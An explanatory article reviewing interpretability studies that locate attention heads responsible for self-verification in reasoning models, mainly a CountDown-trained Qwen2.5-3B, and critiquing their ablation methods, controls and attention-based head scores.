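# Finding the attention heads that carry self-verification in reasoning models, and why the methods disagree

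## Self-verification, attention heads and the CountDown model

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or one of OpenAI's o-series, is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that ended in a correct answer.

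Reasoning models often judge, within their own chain of thought, whether a result they have just produced is right. This is called self-verification. After a line of algebra, for example, a model may write that the result is wrong and start again, or that it works and stop. The judgement matters because it determines whether the model keeps searching or commits to an answer.

A reasoning model's chain of thought is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite a growing line of work on this mismatch and ask whether one could monitor the model's internal states instead. This requires knowing where in the network the model checks its answer. They trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle, searched it for the parts that produce the verdict, and found a few attention heads, which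 are units that copy information from earlier words to the current one. Other ways of choosing the heads gave different sets, and it is not obvious how to interpret the disagreement.

### Checking against the prompt and checking from knowledge

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verification. In context-based verification, the prompt contains the right answer, so the model can check its result against it. In prior-based verification, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model must rely on general knowledge from its training. A puzzle that asks for an equation equal to 28 allows the first kind, because the model can compare its result with the 28 in the prompt. Checking whether "Canberra" is the capital of Australia requires the second.

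Many ordinary problems fall in between. A model that solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 5 can substitute 5 into the equation and compare the result with the 20 in the prompt. The comparison is context-based, but the arithmetic before it is not.

The authors deliberately chose a purely context-based task so that they could predict the mechanism in advance. If the answer sits at a known place in the prompt, some component should fetch it from there. They speculate that similar components are also used in prior-based verification, though it is less obvious where those would appear. Their experiments on the puzzle do not settle this question.

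### The parts of a transformer

The CountDown model started as Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available language model from Alibaba's Qwen team with about three billion parameters. Like most current language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers.

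Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but components in different layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to get a probability for each possible next token.

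The logit lens makes that last comparison early, on the unfinished sum in a middle layer. Lee and colleagues applied it to 300 samples, at the point where their model was about to give its verdict. For correct attempts, the top word at layer 29 was "SUCCESS", and "this", the word the model writes next, became the top word only at layer 33. For failed attempts, the top entry at layer 29 was a Chinese expression meaning "does not conform". The judgement is therefore present in the residual stream several layers before the output word is determined.

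Every layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, and this operation has two parts.

The first part, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines how much the head attends to each token. The head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector of each token up to and including the current one by a key matrix $W_K$ to get that token's key. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the resulting scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

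The second part, the OV circuit, fixes what the head writes. A value matrix $W_V$ extracts something from each token's vector, and an output matrix $W_O$ places the result in the current token's residual stream. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, the head adds

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at token $i$. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the number 28 in the prompt. It then adds 0.3 times $W_O W_V x_{28}$, along with smaller amounts of whatever it draws from the other tokens. The product $W_O W_V$ stays the same whatever the text, which is why researchers can study it without running the model at all. Since the heads of a layer work in parallel and each adds its own output, they can also switch off one head and leave the others in that layer as they were.

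The clean split has limits. Elhage and colleagues worked it out on toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and they left out bias terms and the normalisation before each layer. Qwen2.5 has feed-forward blocks, biases and normalisation. Also, at the token 28, a head in layer 17 reads the residual stream after all the earlier layers have added to it, rather than the bare token, and $W_O W_V$ alone does not show what they added.

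The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In Qwen2.5 it is a gated linear unit (GLU), which one can take apart into thousands of small neurons. Each neuron has three vectors of weights: a gate vector $g$, an up vector $u$ and an output vector $v$. The neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with $g$ and passes it through a curve called SiLU, written $\sigma$ below. It multiplies the result by the dot product of the stream with $u$, and then adds that multiple of $v$ to the stream. For the whole block,

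$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\; v_j .$$

The gate and up vectors therefore determine when a neuron responds, and the output vector determines what it contributes. A neuron whose output vector lies close to the vectors for "yes" and "exactly" makes those words more likely whenever it is active. For negative inputs, SiLU returns a small negative number instead of zero, so a neuron that seems to be off can still add a small multiple of its output vector, sometimes with the sign reversed. Qwen2.5-3B has 11,008 such neurons in each layer, or 396,288 altogether.

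### Heads that share weights

The account so far gives every head its own query, key, value and output weights, but in most recent models heads share some of these weights. When a model generates text, it must reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new token, which slows it down. To reduce this loading, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of key and value weights. This is the same as ordinary multi-head attention if every head has its own group, and is called multi-query attention if all heads are in one group. In tests on T5-XXL, an older Google model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern language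 models.

The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the 3B model with 36 layers, each with 16 query heads and 2 key-value heads. Researchers who refer to its 576 attention heads are counting query heads (36 × 16). A label such as L17H14 means layer 17, head 14. In each layer, heads 0 to 7 share one set of key and value weights and heads 8 to 15 share the other, following the usual grouping described in *TransMLA* (2025).

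The OV circuits of two heads in the same group share $W_V$ and differ only in their slices of the output matrix $W_O$. The heads therefore extract the same value vector from any token they both attend to, but can write it in different directions. They can also attend to different tokens, because each has its own queries.

Sharing key and value weights between heads matters for any method that ranks heads by their weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which compares heads through their weight matrices, handles a small Qwen2 model by repeating the shared key and value weights for every head in the group. This is valid, but the resulting heads are not independent. The smallest set that Lee and colleagues report consists of L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14, which all belong to the same group. Sharing also affects how to switch off a single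 head. Setting the head's slice of $W_O$ to zero, as Lee and colleagues do, silences only that head, whereas setting $W_V$ to zero would silence all eight heads that share it.

### Training on CountDown

CountDown is a number puzzle. The prompt gives three or four numbers and a target, and the player must combine the numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach the target, using each number only once. For example, 19, 36, 55 and 7 can make 65 as 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. Researchers often use CountDown to study reasoning models because solving it usually takes some search.

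Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzle using the recipe of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model received an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for placing its chain of thought between tags that mark where thinking begins and ends. Neither reward depended directly on whether the model checked its work.

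Training of this kind tends to make a model's output less varied, which is called mode collapse. Developers usually consider this a defect, but it was useful here because the CountDown model came to use one rigid layout. It lists one attempt per line and ends each with "(this works)" if the attempt reached the target or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)" if it did not.

In the paper's example, the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. It restates the task and then makes five attempts. The last column below, added here, shows the true value of each expression.

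| Attempt | Working as the model wrote it | Mark | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | (not 28) | 6 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 26 + 20 = 46 | (not 28) | 46 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 54 − 20 = 34 | (not 28) | 34 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 54 + 20 = 74 | (not 28) | 74 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 560 / 20 = 28 | (this works) | 28 |

Everything the researchers did next relies on two positions in this text. The first is the target, which is the 28 in the user's request for an equation that equals 28. The second is the verdict, which comes just after the opening bracket at the end of each attempt, where the next word will be either "this" or "not". By then the result of the attempt is already in the text, so the model only has to compare it with the target.

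The first row shows how narrow this check is. The model calculated 40 − 14 as 10 instead of 26, and its verdict was right only because the true value is not 28 either. In another trace from the paper, a similar error made the model reject a correct answer. The numbers were 3, 87 and 38, and the target was 46. The model first tried 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but it calculated the result as 113 and marked it "(not 46)". In this model, self-verification means comparing a written result with a written target, and nothing in these traces suggests that it also checks the calculation that produced the result.

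The layout also gives the model more than one place to find the target. By the time the model reaches the fifth attempt in the table, the target, 28, has appeared once in the prompt, once in the model's restatement of the task and four times in the marks on failed attempts. A head could in principle read it from any of these places, so a search that looks only for attention on the prompt would miss a head that reads a later copy.

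Even so, the fixed format removes most of the usual difficulties in studying a verdict. A simple text search finds every verdict, and the word "this" or "not" labels it with the model's decision, so Lee and colleagues could collect 327,680 labelled examples without anyone reading them. The outcome is also easy to measure, as a shift of probability from one word to another at a known position.

Free-form reasoning has none of this structure. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) notes that verification can take different forms in the text, depending on the problem and the pattern of reasoning around it. The study had to split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines before looking for relevant heads. The CountDown format avoids this difficulty, but a mechanism that fills in one word in a fixed slot may be simpler than whatever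 produces a doubt in the middle of a long proof.

### What "previous-token head" means here

Lee and colleagues call the heads they search among "previous-token heads", which readers who know the term from elsewhere will probably misread. In most work on transformers, a previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one. Induction heads rely on information from these heads to continue a repeated sequence, which they do by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it.

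The paper uses the term differently, and describes it in two ways. Its introduction describes heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, which other researchers usually call duplicate-token heads. The working definition, however, is the numerical rule that the analysis uses to select heads, which requires a head to put at least 10% of its attention on the target number in the prompt.

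The two descriptions are nearly equivalent when an attempt succeeds, because the number just written equals the target. When an attempt fails, a head that attends to repetitions would have no match for the result in the prompt's target, while a head that always attends to the target would still do so. Lee and colleagues measured attention only on correct attempts, so the rule admits both kinds of head, even though they would have different functions. A head that always attends to the target supplies one side of a comparison, which some other component has to complete. If a head responds only to a match, its QK circuit has already made the comparison.

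### The claim that a few heads carry the check

Localisation is the claim that a few components carry a behaviour. "Carry" can mean that the components are necessary, so the behaviour fails without them, that they are sufficient, so the behaviour survives when little else is left, or that they are the only ones that produce it.

Lee and colleagues claim that certain attention heads are necessary for self-verification. They report that switching off as few as three of the 576 heads makes the model reject correct answers it used to accept. They do not claim that these three are unique, and their appendix lists other sets of heads with the same effect. They also say they have not found a full verification circuit.

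Elhage and colleagues had already given some reason to expect this looseness. They noted that a head may put no attention on a token because another head attends to it and plays the same role. When heads can substitute for one another, the weights and attention patterns show which heads could take part in a check, but testing whether the model depends on those heads requires removing them.

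## Testing heads by disabling them

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues. In 2019, they switched off the 144 heads of BERT, an older Google language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little.

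Heads can substitute for one another, so removing one of a pair may change little even when removing both changes a lot. Lee and colleagues disable sets of heads together, so their test can detect this.

### The procedure

The test uses 300 problems for which the CountDown model finds a correct solution and marks it as correct. The model generates 100 tokens for each problem. Whenever it is about to give a verdict on an attempt, the researchers disable the chosen heads by setting their output weights to zero. The heads work as usual while the model does the arithmetic and picks its next attempt, so a changed verdict is unlikely to result from errors in those steps.

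The intervention succeeds on a problem if the model writes a correct solution within the 100 tokens but fails to validate it. In a full success, the model marks the correct attempt as wrong and keeps searching. Lee and colleagues count it as a partial success when the model marks the attempt as wrong but then gives it as the answer anyway. In their example, where the target is 62, the model writes 68 − 11 + 5 = 62, adds "(not 62)", and continues with "So, the answer is 68 - 11 + 5".

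Partial successes, in which the model gave the wrong verdict but still treated the attempt as a solution, are hard to interpret. The heads come back on after the verdict, so they may have compared the two numbers a few tokens late. Alternatively, other components may have detected the match while those heads were off, in which case the disabled heads control the word in the bracket but not all of the model's information about the result. Keeping the heads off until the end of the text would help distinguish these explanations.

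### Results for 33 heads, three heads and random heads

In the second version of the paper, 33 heads (5.7% of the total) meet the 10% rule for previous-token heads, up from 25 in the first version. Switching off all 33 makes the model reject nearly every correct solution. Switching off only L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10 has much the same effect. Lee and colleagues picked these three by how strongly the heads' weights would activate certain feed-forward neurons. The paper plots the exact rates in a chart and describes both results in the text as "near perfect".

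Disabling attention heads changes the predictions in the late layers as well as the final word. Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens to 300 correct attempts with the heads disabled. In the last layer, the top word changed from "this", with an average probability of 0.98, to "not", with 1.00. Words such as "SUCCESS" no longer appeared among the top entries in any of the late layers they show, and "does not conform" was the top entry at layer 28.

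To check whether removing any heads would disable verification, Lee and colleagues also switched off random sets of 33 heads and of three heads, with five draws of each size. These draws control for the number of heads removed, but five is very few. If none of five random sets disabled verification, as many as 45% of all sets of that size could still do so, at the 95% confidence level.

Random draws from the whole model also don't test the choice among the 33 previous-token heads. About 84% of all possible sets of three contain none of the 33, so a difference between random heads and the chosen three could come entirely from the attention rule rather than from the score used to pick the three from that pool. Comparing the chosen three with random sets from within the 33 would test the score itself, and there are only 5,456 such sets.

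Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used much stricter controls on a simple copying task in a model with 144 heads. Huang chose the five most important heads on one part of the data and measured the effect of disabling them on another part. Huang then compared this with the effect of disabling random heads, using 1,000 draws that included heads matched by layer. The chosen five had a substantially larger effect (p = 0.001). With five draws, the same kind of calculation cannot give a p-value below 1/6, however large the effect. Matching by layer would be especially useful for the CountDown model because its three chosen heads are all in layer 17, and removing any heads from that layer may affect verdicts.

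Lee and colleagues zero each head's own output weights, which avoids an error that Huang describes. Some implementations zero a slice of the attention block's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads. This removes part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. In Huang's experiment, the importance scores from the faulty method barely correlated with those from the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

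### When to stop adding heads

To turn a ranking of heads into a list, Lee and colleagues disable the top head, then the top two, and so on until the success rate, counting partial successes, reaches 100%. The lists in the paper's appendix differ because the researchers changed the ranking but kept the same test and stopping rule.

The length of a list depends on the ranking as well as on the model. Suppose the model rejects correct answers only when heads A, B and C are all off, and the ranking is A, X, B, Y, C. The procedure returns all five heads, although X and Y contribute nothing. Switching each listed head back on in turn, and checking whether the model still rejects correct answers, would identify heads like X and Y. The stopping rule doesn't include this check, so a head's presence on a list is weak evidence that it contributes.

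The rule also stops at the first set that works, so it never tests the heads further down the ranking. Because it requires a perfect score, it adds another head even when the current set works on 299 of 300 problems. A list of 15 heads might have reached 99% after the first four and needed the other 11 only for the last few problems.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes heads in ranked order, measuring performance at fixed counts (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, up to every head in the model), and plots five random orderings for comparison. The full curve shows how quickly performance falls and whether the ranking beats chance at each count, while a stopping rule gives only one number.

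Lee and colleagues describe only one test set, so they seem to have used the same 300 problems to decide where to end the list and to measure how well it performed. This reuse can't account for an effect as large as that of the three heads. It matters more for the exact length of a list, which might change with a different 300 problems.

### A test made up of correct attempts

The test set contains only problems where the model originally accepted a correct solution, and the success rate counts only what happens to correct solutions. An intervention that made the model write "not" regardless of the result would get a perfect score. An intervention that removed the model's ability to compare the result with the target would also get a perfect score, if the model writes "not" when it has no evidence of a match.

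An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the verdict is "this" when the sum of several scores is positive and "not" when it is negative. A constant head adds 4 on every attempt. A checking head adds 4 if the result matches the target and −2 if it doesn't. The rest of the model adds −5.

| Heads switched off | Total on a correct attempt | Total on a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −3 |
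| Constant head | −1 | −7 |
| Checking head | −1 | −1 |

Disabling either head makes the model reject the correct attempt, so a test that used only correct attempts would give both the same score. But when the constant head is disabled, the totals for correct and wrong attempts still differ by 6, so the comparison still works and only the threshold is wrong. Disabling the checking head removes that difference.

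Including wrong attempts would therefore make the test much more informative, provided that the researchers recorded probabilities as well as words. In this example the model writes "not" on the wrong attempt in all three rows, so a count of verdicts would show no change. The useful measurement is how much the relative probability of "this" and "not" differs between correct and wrong attempts, before and after ablation. If the heads carry the check, ablating them should shrink that difference towards zero.

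Much of the material for such a test already exists, because the model usually makes several wrong attempts before the right one, and the procedure disables the heads at each of those verdicts too. Lee and colleagues also report logit-lens results for ordinary failed attempts. The average probability of "not" in the last layer was 0.25 for these, compared with 1.00 for correct attempts with heads disabled. Ablation may therefore push the model harder towards "not" than a real mismatch does. However, the comparison is imperfect. The other top entries for failed attempts include digits and an opening bracket, so some of those readings may come from a slightly different point in the text.

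### Whether a changed judgement follows correctness

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) built an experiment around the same distinction, using nine mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a feed-forward block contains many smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The models judged solutions supplied in the prompt instead of their own, and the main intervention was on routers, not attention heads. Its method of measuring the effect would work just as well for heads.

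The researchers assemble 290 pairs of solutions, with both solutions in a pair addressing the same problem. In each pair, one solution makes its first error at a particular step, and the other is correct at that step. The model judges the step as CORRECT or INCORRECT, and the researchers record a margin $M$, the log probability of INCORRECT minus that of CORRECT, averaged per token. They then copy internal activations from the model's run on one solution, the donor, into its run on another, the receiver, without changing the receiver's text.

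Their first measure, $T$, swaps activations within a pair in both directions. If $x_{C \leftarrow E}$ is the correct solution run with activations from the erroneous one, and $x_{E \leftarrow C}$ is the reverse, then

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[M(x_{C \leftarrow E}) - M(x_C)\big] - \big[M(x_{E \leftarrow C}) - M(x_E)\big]\Big).$$

$T$ is positive if, on average, the receivers move towards the donor's label. But an intervention that only erases the judgement also makes $T$ positive. If the margins start at −2 for the correct solution and +2 for the erroneous one, and both go to 0, $T$ is 2 even though no information about correctness has passed from donor to receiver.

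The second measure, $D$, avoids this by keeping the receiver $r$ fixed and taking a correct donor $C'$ and an erroneous donor $E'$ from another problem:

$$D = M(x_{r \leftarrow E'}) - M(x_{r \leftarrow C'}).$$

If both donors only erase the judgement, the two terms are equal and $D$ is 0. $D$ is positive only when the erroneous donor shifts the receiver further towards INCORRECT than the correct donor does.

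The two measures gave different results. When Du and colleagues replaced the router's scores in all layers and throughout the step, $T$ was positive in all nine models and larger than for random changes of the same size, though only barely in OLMoE. $D$, averaged over the two kinds of receiver, was clearly positive only in GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.070 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.123). The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher $T$ than GPT-OSS-20B, 0.43 against 0.30, but a $D$ of −0.005. Yet simple classifiers could predict correctness from the router's scores in all eight models where the researchers tried it.

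Counting changed verdicts would have been misleading. Activations from the paired solution changed 6% to 23% of verdicts, depending on the model, but activations from a different problem changed more in every model (7% to 35%).

$D$ can detect dependence on correctness where it exists. When Du and colleagues replaced the residual stream itself, in one layer and at the last token of the step, $D$ was positive in eight of the nine models for both correct and erroneous receivers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it was 0.73 for correct receivers and 0.59 for erroneous ones. A positive $D$ doesn't fully isolate correctness, though, because correct and erroneous donors also differ in wording. Eight models were eligible for a check on one such surface difference, and six passed.

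The success rate in the CountDown test is closer to a count of changed verdicts than to $D$. An equivalent of $D$ would be easy to set up. The researchers could take a correct attempt and replace the three heads' outputs with those from a donor, which is an attempt at another puzzle with the same target. They would do this first with a correct donor and then with a wrong one. If the heads signal a match, only the wrong donor would change the verdict to "not". If they supply the target number or add a constant, neither donor would change the verdict, and a donor with a different target could then distinguish these two possibilities.

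### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Lee and colleagues replace a head's output with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. A head may never output a value close to zero during normal operation.

The main alternatives replace the head's output with a more typical value. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation uses its output on another input, either random or chosen to differ from the original in one respect. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

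*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into a reference mean $\mu$ and a part that varies with the input $x$:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both the head's mean output $\mu$ and its input-dependent variation $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes only $\delta(x)$, while resampling replaces $\delta(x)$ with the variation from a different input. A head with a large $\mu$ and almost no variation can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under the other two.

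The constant head in the example above is such a case. Zeroing it makes the model reject correct answers, but mean ablation changes nothing because the head's average output is also 4. Some real heads also have outputs that barely vary. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) found that mean ablation of the first-layer heads of a small model raised its mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and concluded that the heads' outputs hardly depended on the input.

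Zeroing a head can also exaggerate its importance. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that removing even an irrelevant component can give later components unusual inputs. In that study, preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The risk grows with the number of heads zeroed, so it is greater for the set of 33 than for the set of three. Zeroing the heads only at the verdict reduces the damage to the rest of the text, but later layers still have to produce the verdict from an unusual input.

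Mean and resample ablation have their own difficulty, because the result depends on the reference texts. In the checking-head example, if the average covers all attempts and one in five is correct, the head's mean output is −0.8. Substituting that mean lowers the total on a correct attempt to −1.8, so the model rejects the answer, as expected if the head carries the check. If the average covers only correct attempts, the mean is 4 and the verdict on a correct attempt stays "this". The model would now accept wrong answers too, but a test on correct attempts would miss this and make the head look useless.

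With resampling, a stopping rule that waits for a perfect score would keep adding heads even after it included the one that does all the checking. Replacing that head's output with its output on a random attempt would bring in a "match" signal one time in five, so ablating it would succeed on only 80% of problems. Drawing the replacements only from wrong attempts would solve this.

The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 when five random heads were disabled. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that help a model get from an item such as "Monday" to the next one, found that replacing mean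 ablation with resample ablation had little effect on its main results.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, the practical forms of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study kept to zero ablation, which removes heads completely, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads in some way. The CountDown result supports the same claim about L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10. Showing that the model needs what these heads write about a particular attempt would require keeping their average output and removing only the part that varies.

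## Scoring heads by where they attend

The CountDown model has 576 attention heads, which make about 31.7 million possible sets of three. That is too many to disable in turn, so researchers first score the heads and then test the highest scorers. The simplest scores use attention. A head can only pass on information from tokens it attends to, so a head that fetches the target for a comparison has to attend to it.

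### Attention density

Lee and colleagues take traces in which the model reaches the right answer and stop each one just before the verdict. For each head, they measure the share of attention from this position that goes to the target number in the prompt. Heads with a share of at least 10% become candidates. Attention density then ranks the candidates by this share, and the usual stopping rule determines how many are listed.

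The paper gives no formula for combining the traces, but an average is the natural reading. If $v_n$ is the position just before the verdict in trace $n$, and $t_n$ is the position of the target in the prompt, the density of head $h$ over $N$ traces is

$$d_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{h}_{v_n t_n}.$$

A threshold of 10% is fairly demanding. If 250 tokens precede the verdict, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each of them 0.4%, and the threshold is 25 times that. Of the 33 heads that pass, 32 are in layer 22 or earlier and the other is in layer 31. This fits the idea that heads retrieve the target in the first part of the network and later layers turn the comparison into a word. When the heads are sorted by density, the top eight are enough to disable verification.

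The filter can still miss heads that attend to later copies of the target. In the example with target 28, a head that gave 8% of its attention to each of the six copies before the fifth attempt would give the target 48% in total but fail the filter, because only the copy in the prompt counts. Lee and colleagues apply their other scores only to the heads that pass, so a head that fails cannot be selected later.

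Measuring density on failed attempts as well would help separate heads that respond only to a match from heads that always attend to the target, because density should fall sharply for the first group and stay about the same for the second.

### When the prompt holds no answer

Density suits CountDown because the target's known place in the prompt tells the researcher which token to measure.

Prior-based verification has no such token. When a model checks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, the prompt contains "Australia", but the fact that links the two names is in the model's weights. High density on "Australia" at the verdict would not show whether the head attends there because the model is recalling the capital, or because the sentence is about Australia and any continuation would need the name.

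Long derivations contain many tokens that a check could use, but the relevant one changes from one check to the next. It may be a number in the question, a line the model wrote two steps earlier or a formula from much further back. Researchers who study freer reasoning have therefore measured attention between whole sentences, or between the chain of thought and the final answer. These measures don't require choosing a target token, but they are much less closely tied to checking.

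### Receiver heads

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten difficult maths problems. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

For each head, they average the attention between the tokens of every pair of sentences. This gives $\bar{A}_{ij}$, the attention that sentence $i$ pays to an earlier sentence $j$. They then average over the later sentences that are at least four away, to get the attention that sentence $j$ receives from a distance:

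$$r_j = \frac{1}{|L_j|}\sum_{i \in L_j} \bar{A}_{ij}, \qquad L_j = \{\, i : i \ge j+4 \,\}.$$

The head's score is the kurtosis of these values, a standard measure of how far a distribution is dominated by a few extreme values. For $n$ sentences with mean $\bar{r}$, it is

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \bar{r})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \bar{r})^2\right)^2}.$$

Suppose a chain has ten sentences. A head that attends more to one of them and equally to the other nine has a kurtosis of about 8.1. A head that attends more to five of them, with equal attention within each group of five, has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Multiplying all the attention values by ten doesn't change the kurtosis, so a head can have a high kurtosis even if these sentences receive only a tiny share of its attention. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over the 20 chains and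 call the highest-scoring heads receiver heads.

The scores are reasonably stable. Heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, though randomly selected heads reached 0.45.

Receiver heads attend to more than checking. When a language model sorted the sentences by type, those that checked earlier work received a lot of attention from these heads, but so did those that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty. Calculations received little. The same three types received the most attention in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Position in the chain may account for part of the pattern, because later sentences compete with more predecessors for attention but are also closer to the sentences that follow them. Bogdan and colleagues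 explored this confound and found no sign that it overturned their results, but they corrected for it only minimally.

The direction of attention matters more here. Density measures attention from a verdict to its evidence, while the receiver score measures attention to a sentence from everything after it. A head that gets a high receiver score by attending to "Let me verify" does so after the model has written those words, and may only be using the outcome of the check. To find the heads that carry out the check, we would need to measure attention from the checking sentence back to whatever it checks.

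Another experiment in *Thought Anchors* comes closer to this. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predicted words changed in each later sentence. In one chain, the model converted a base-16 number to 419,430, later decided to check the conversion, and then confirmed it. Blocking the sentence with the original result markedly affected both the sentence that began the check and the one that confirmed the value. This links a real check to the original result, but it doesn't show which heads were involved, because the researchers blocked attention in every layer and head at once.

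Bogdan and colleagues also ablated the receiver heads. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 maths problems and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the same number of other heads in each layer.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Ablating 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads, was significantly worse than ablating 512 controls (p = 0.02). Some layers had too few other heads, so their controls included some receiver heads, which probably made the gap smaller.

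Matching the controls by layer makes the comparison fair, but the experiment measured the accuracy of final answers, not how often the model caught its own mistakes. Accuracy also depends on planning and arithmetic, so a model that has lost a quarter of its heads could be failing at planning, arithmetic or self-verification.

An informal follow-up on an online forum ablated only 20 receiver heads in distilled R1 models, using one maths problem and 12 generated continuations. After the ablation, sentences that stated a plan had more influence on the outcome, and calculations had less. Ablating 20 random heads lowered the influence of most sentence types. This difference could easily be noise, because the experiment used one problem and one random set of heads. The experiment did not measure error-catching either.

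### Attention from the final answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, scored heads by how much of their attention goes from the final answer back to the chain of thought. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of tokens in the final answer and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of tokens in the chain, the score is

$$F_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}}\;\sum_{j \in \mathcal{R}} A^h_{ij}.$$

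They applied it to three distilled R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 100 responses per model from each of two question sets. They called the top ten heads in each model "reasoning-focus heads". Most of these are in the middle layers.

The score adds up attention over the whole chain, so heads that attend to everything score high. If the chain makes up 80% of the text, a head with even attention scores about 0.8 without focusing on anything. Zhang and colleagues found early heads with nearly uniform attention to punctuation and prepositions, including one in the first layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, and attributed their high scores to this length bias.

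The researchers then plotted the attention of one head per model on three maths responses each. As the model writes its answer, the head's attention usually moves forward through the chain, and it often stops near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects that these words start a check or another solution. A simpler interpretation is that the head helps copy the worked solution into the answer and stops where the solution ends. The head would then be attending to the solution and skipping the check. However, some plots show further paths that begin and end at such words, which could be checks or alternative solutions.

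Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another, rather than ablating these heads. They patched between pairs of simple comparison questions with different answers. In one example, replacing the residual stream at the decisive word of the chain moved the model's preference up to about halfway towards the other answer. The effect passed from the chain to the final answer in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. This shows that the answer depends on the chain, but the residual stream contains the output of every component, so the result can't be attributed to particular heads.

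One of their examples does involve a check. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had simplified an expression to 6r² − 4r, losing a constant term of −24. It then wrote "Wait", compared its result with the form Ar² + Br + C that the question asked for, stated that C is 0, and declared the result correct. At that point a reasoning-focus head, L16H2, gave about five times the average head's attention to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have confused the vanished cubic term with the constant. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single trace, and nobody removed the head to see whether the mistake would disappear.

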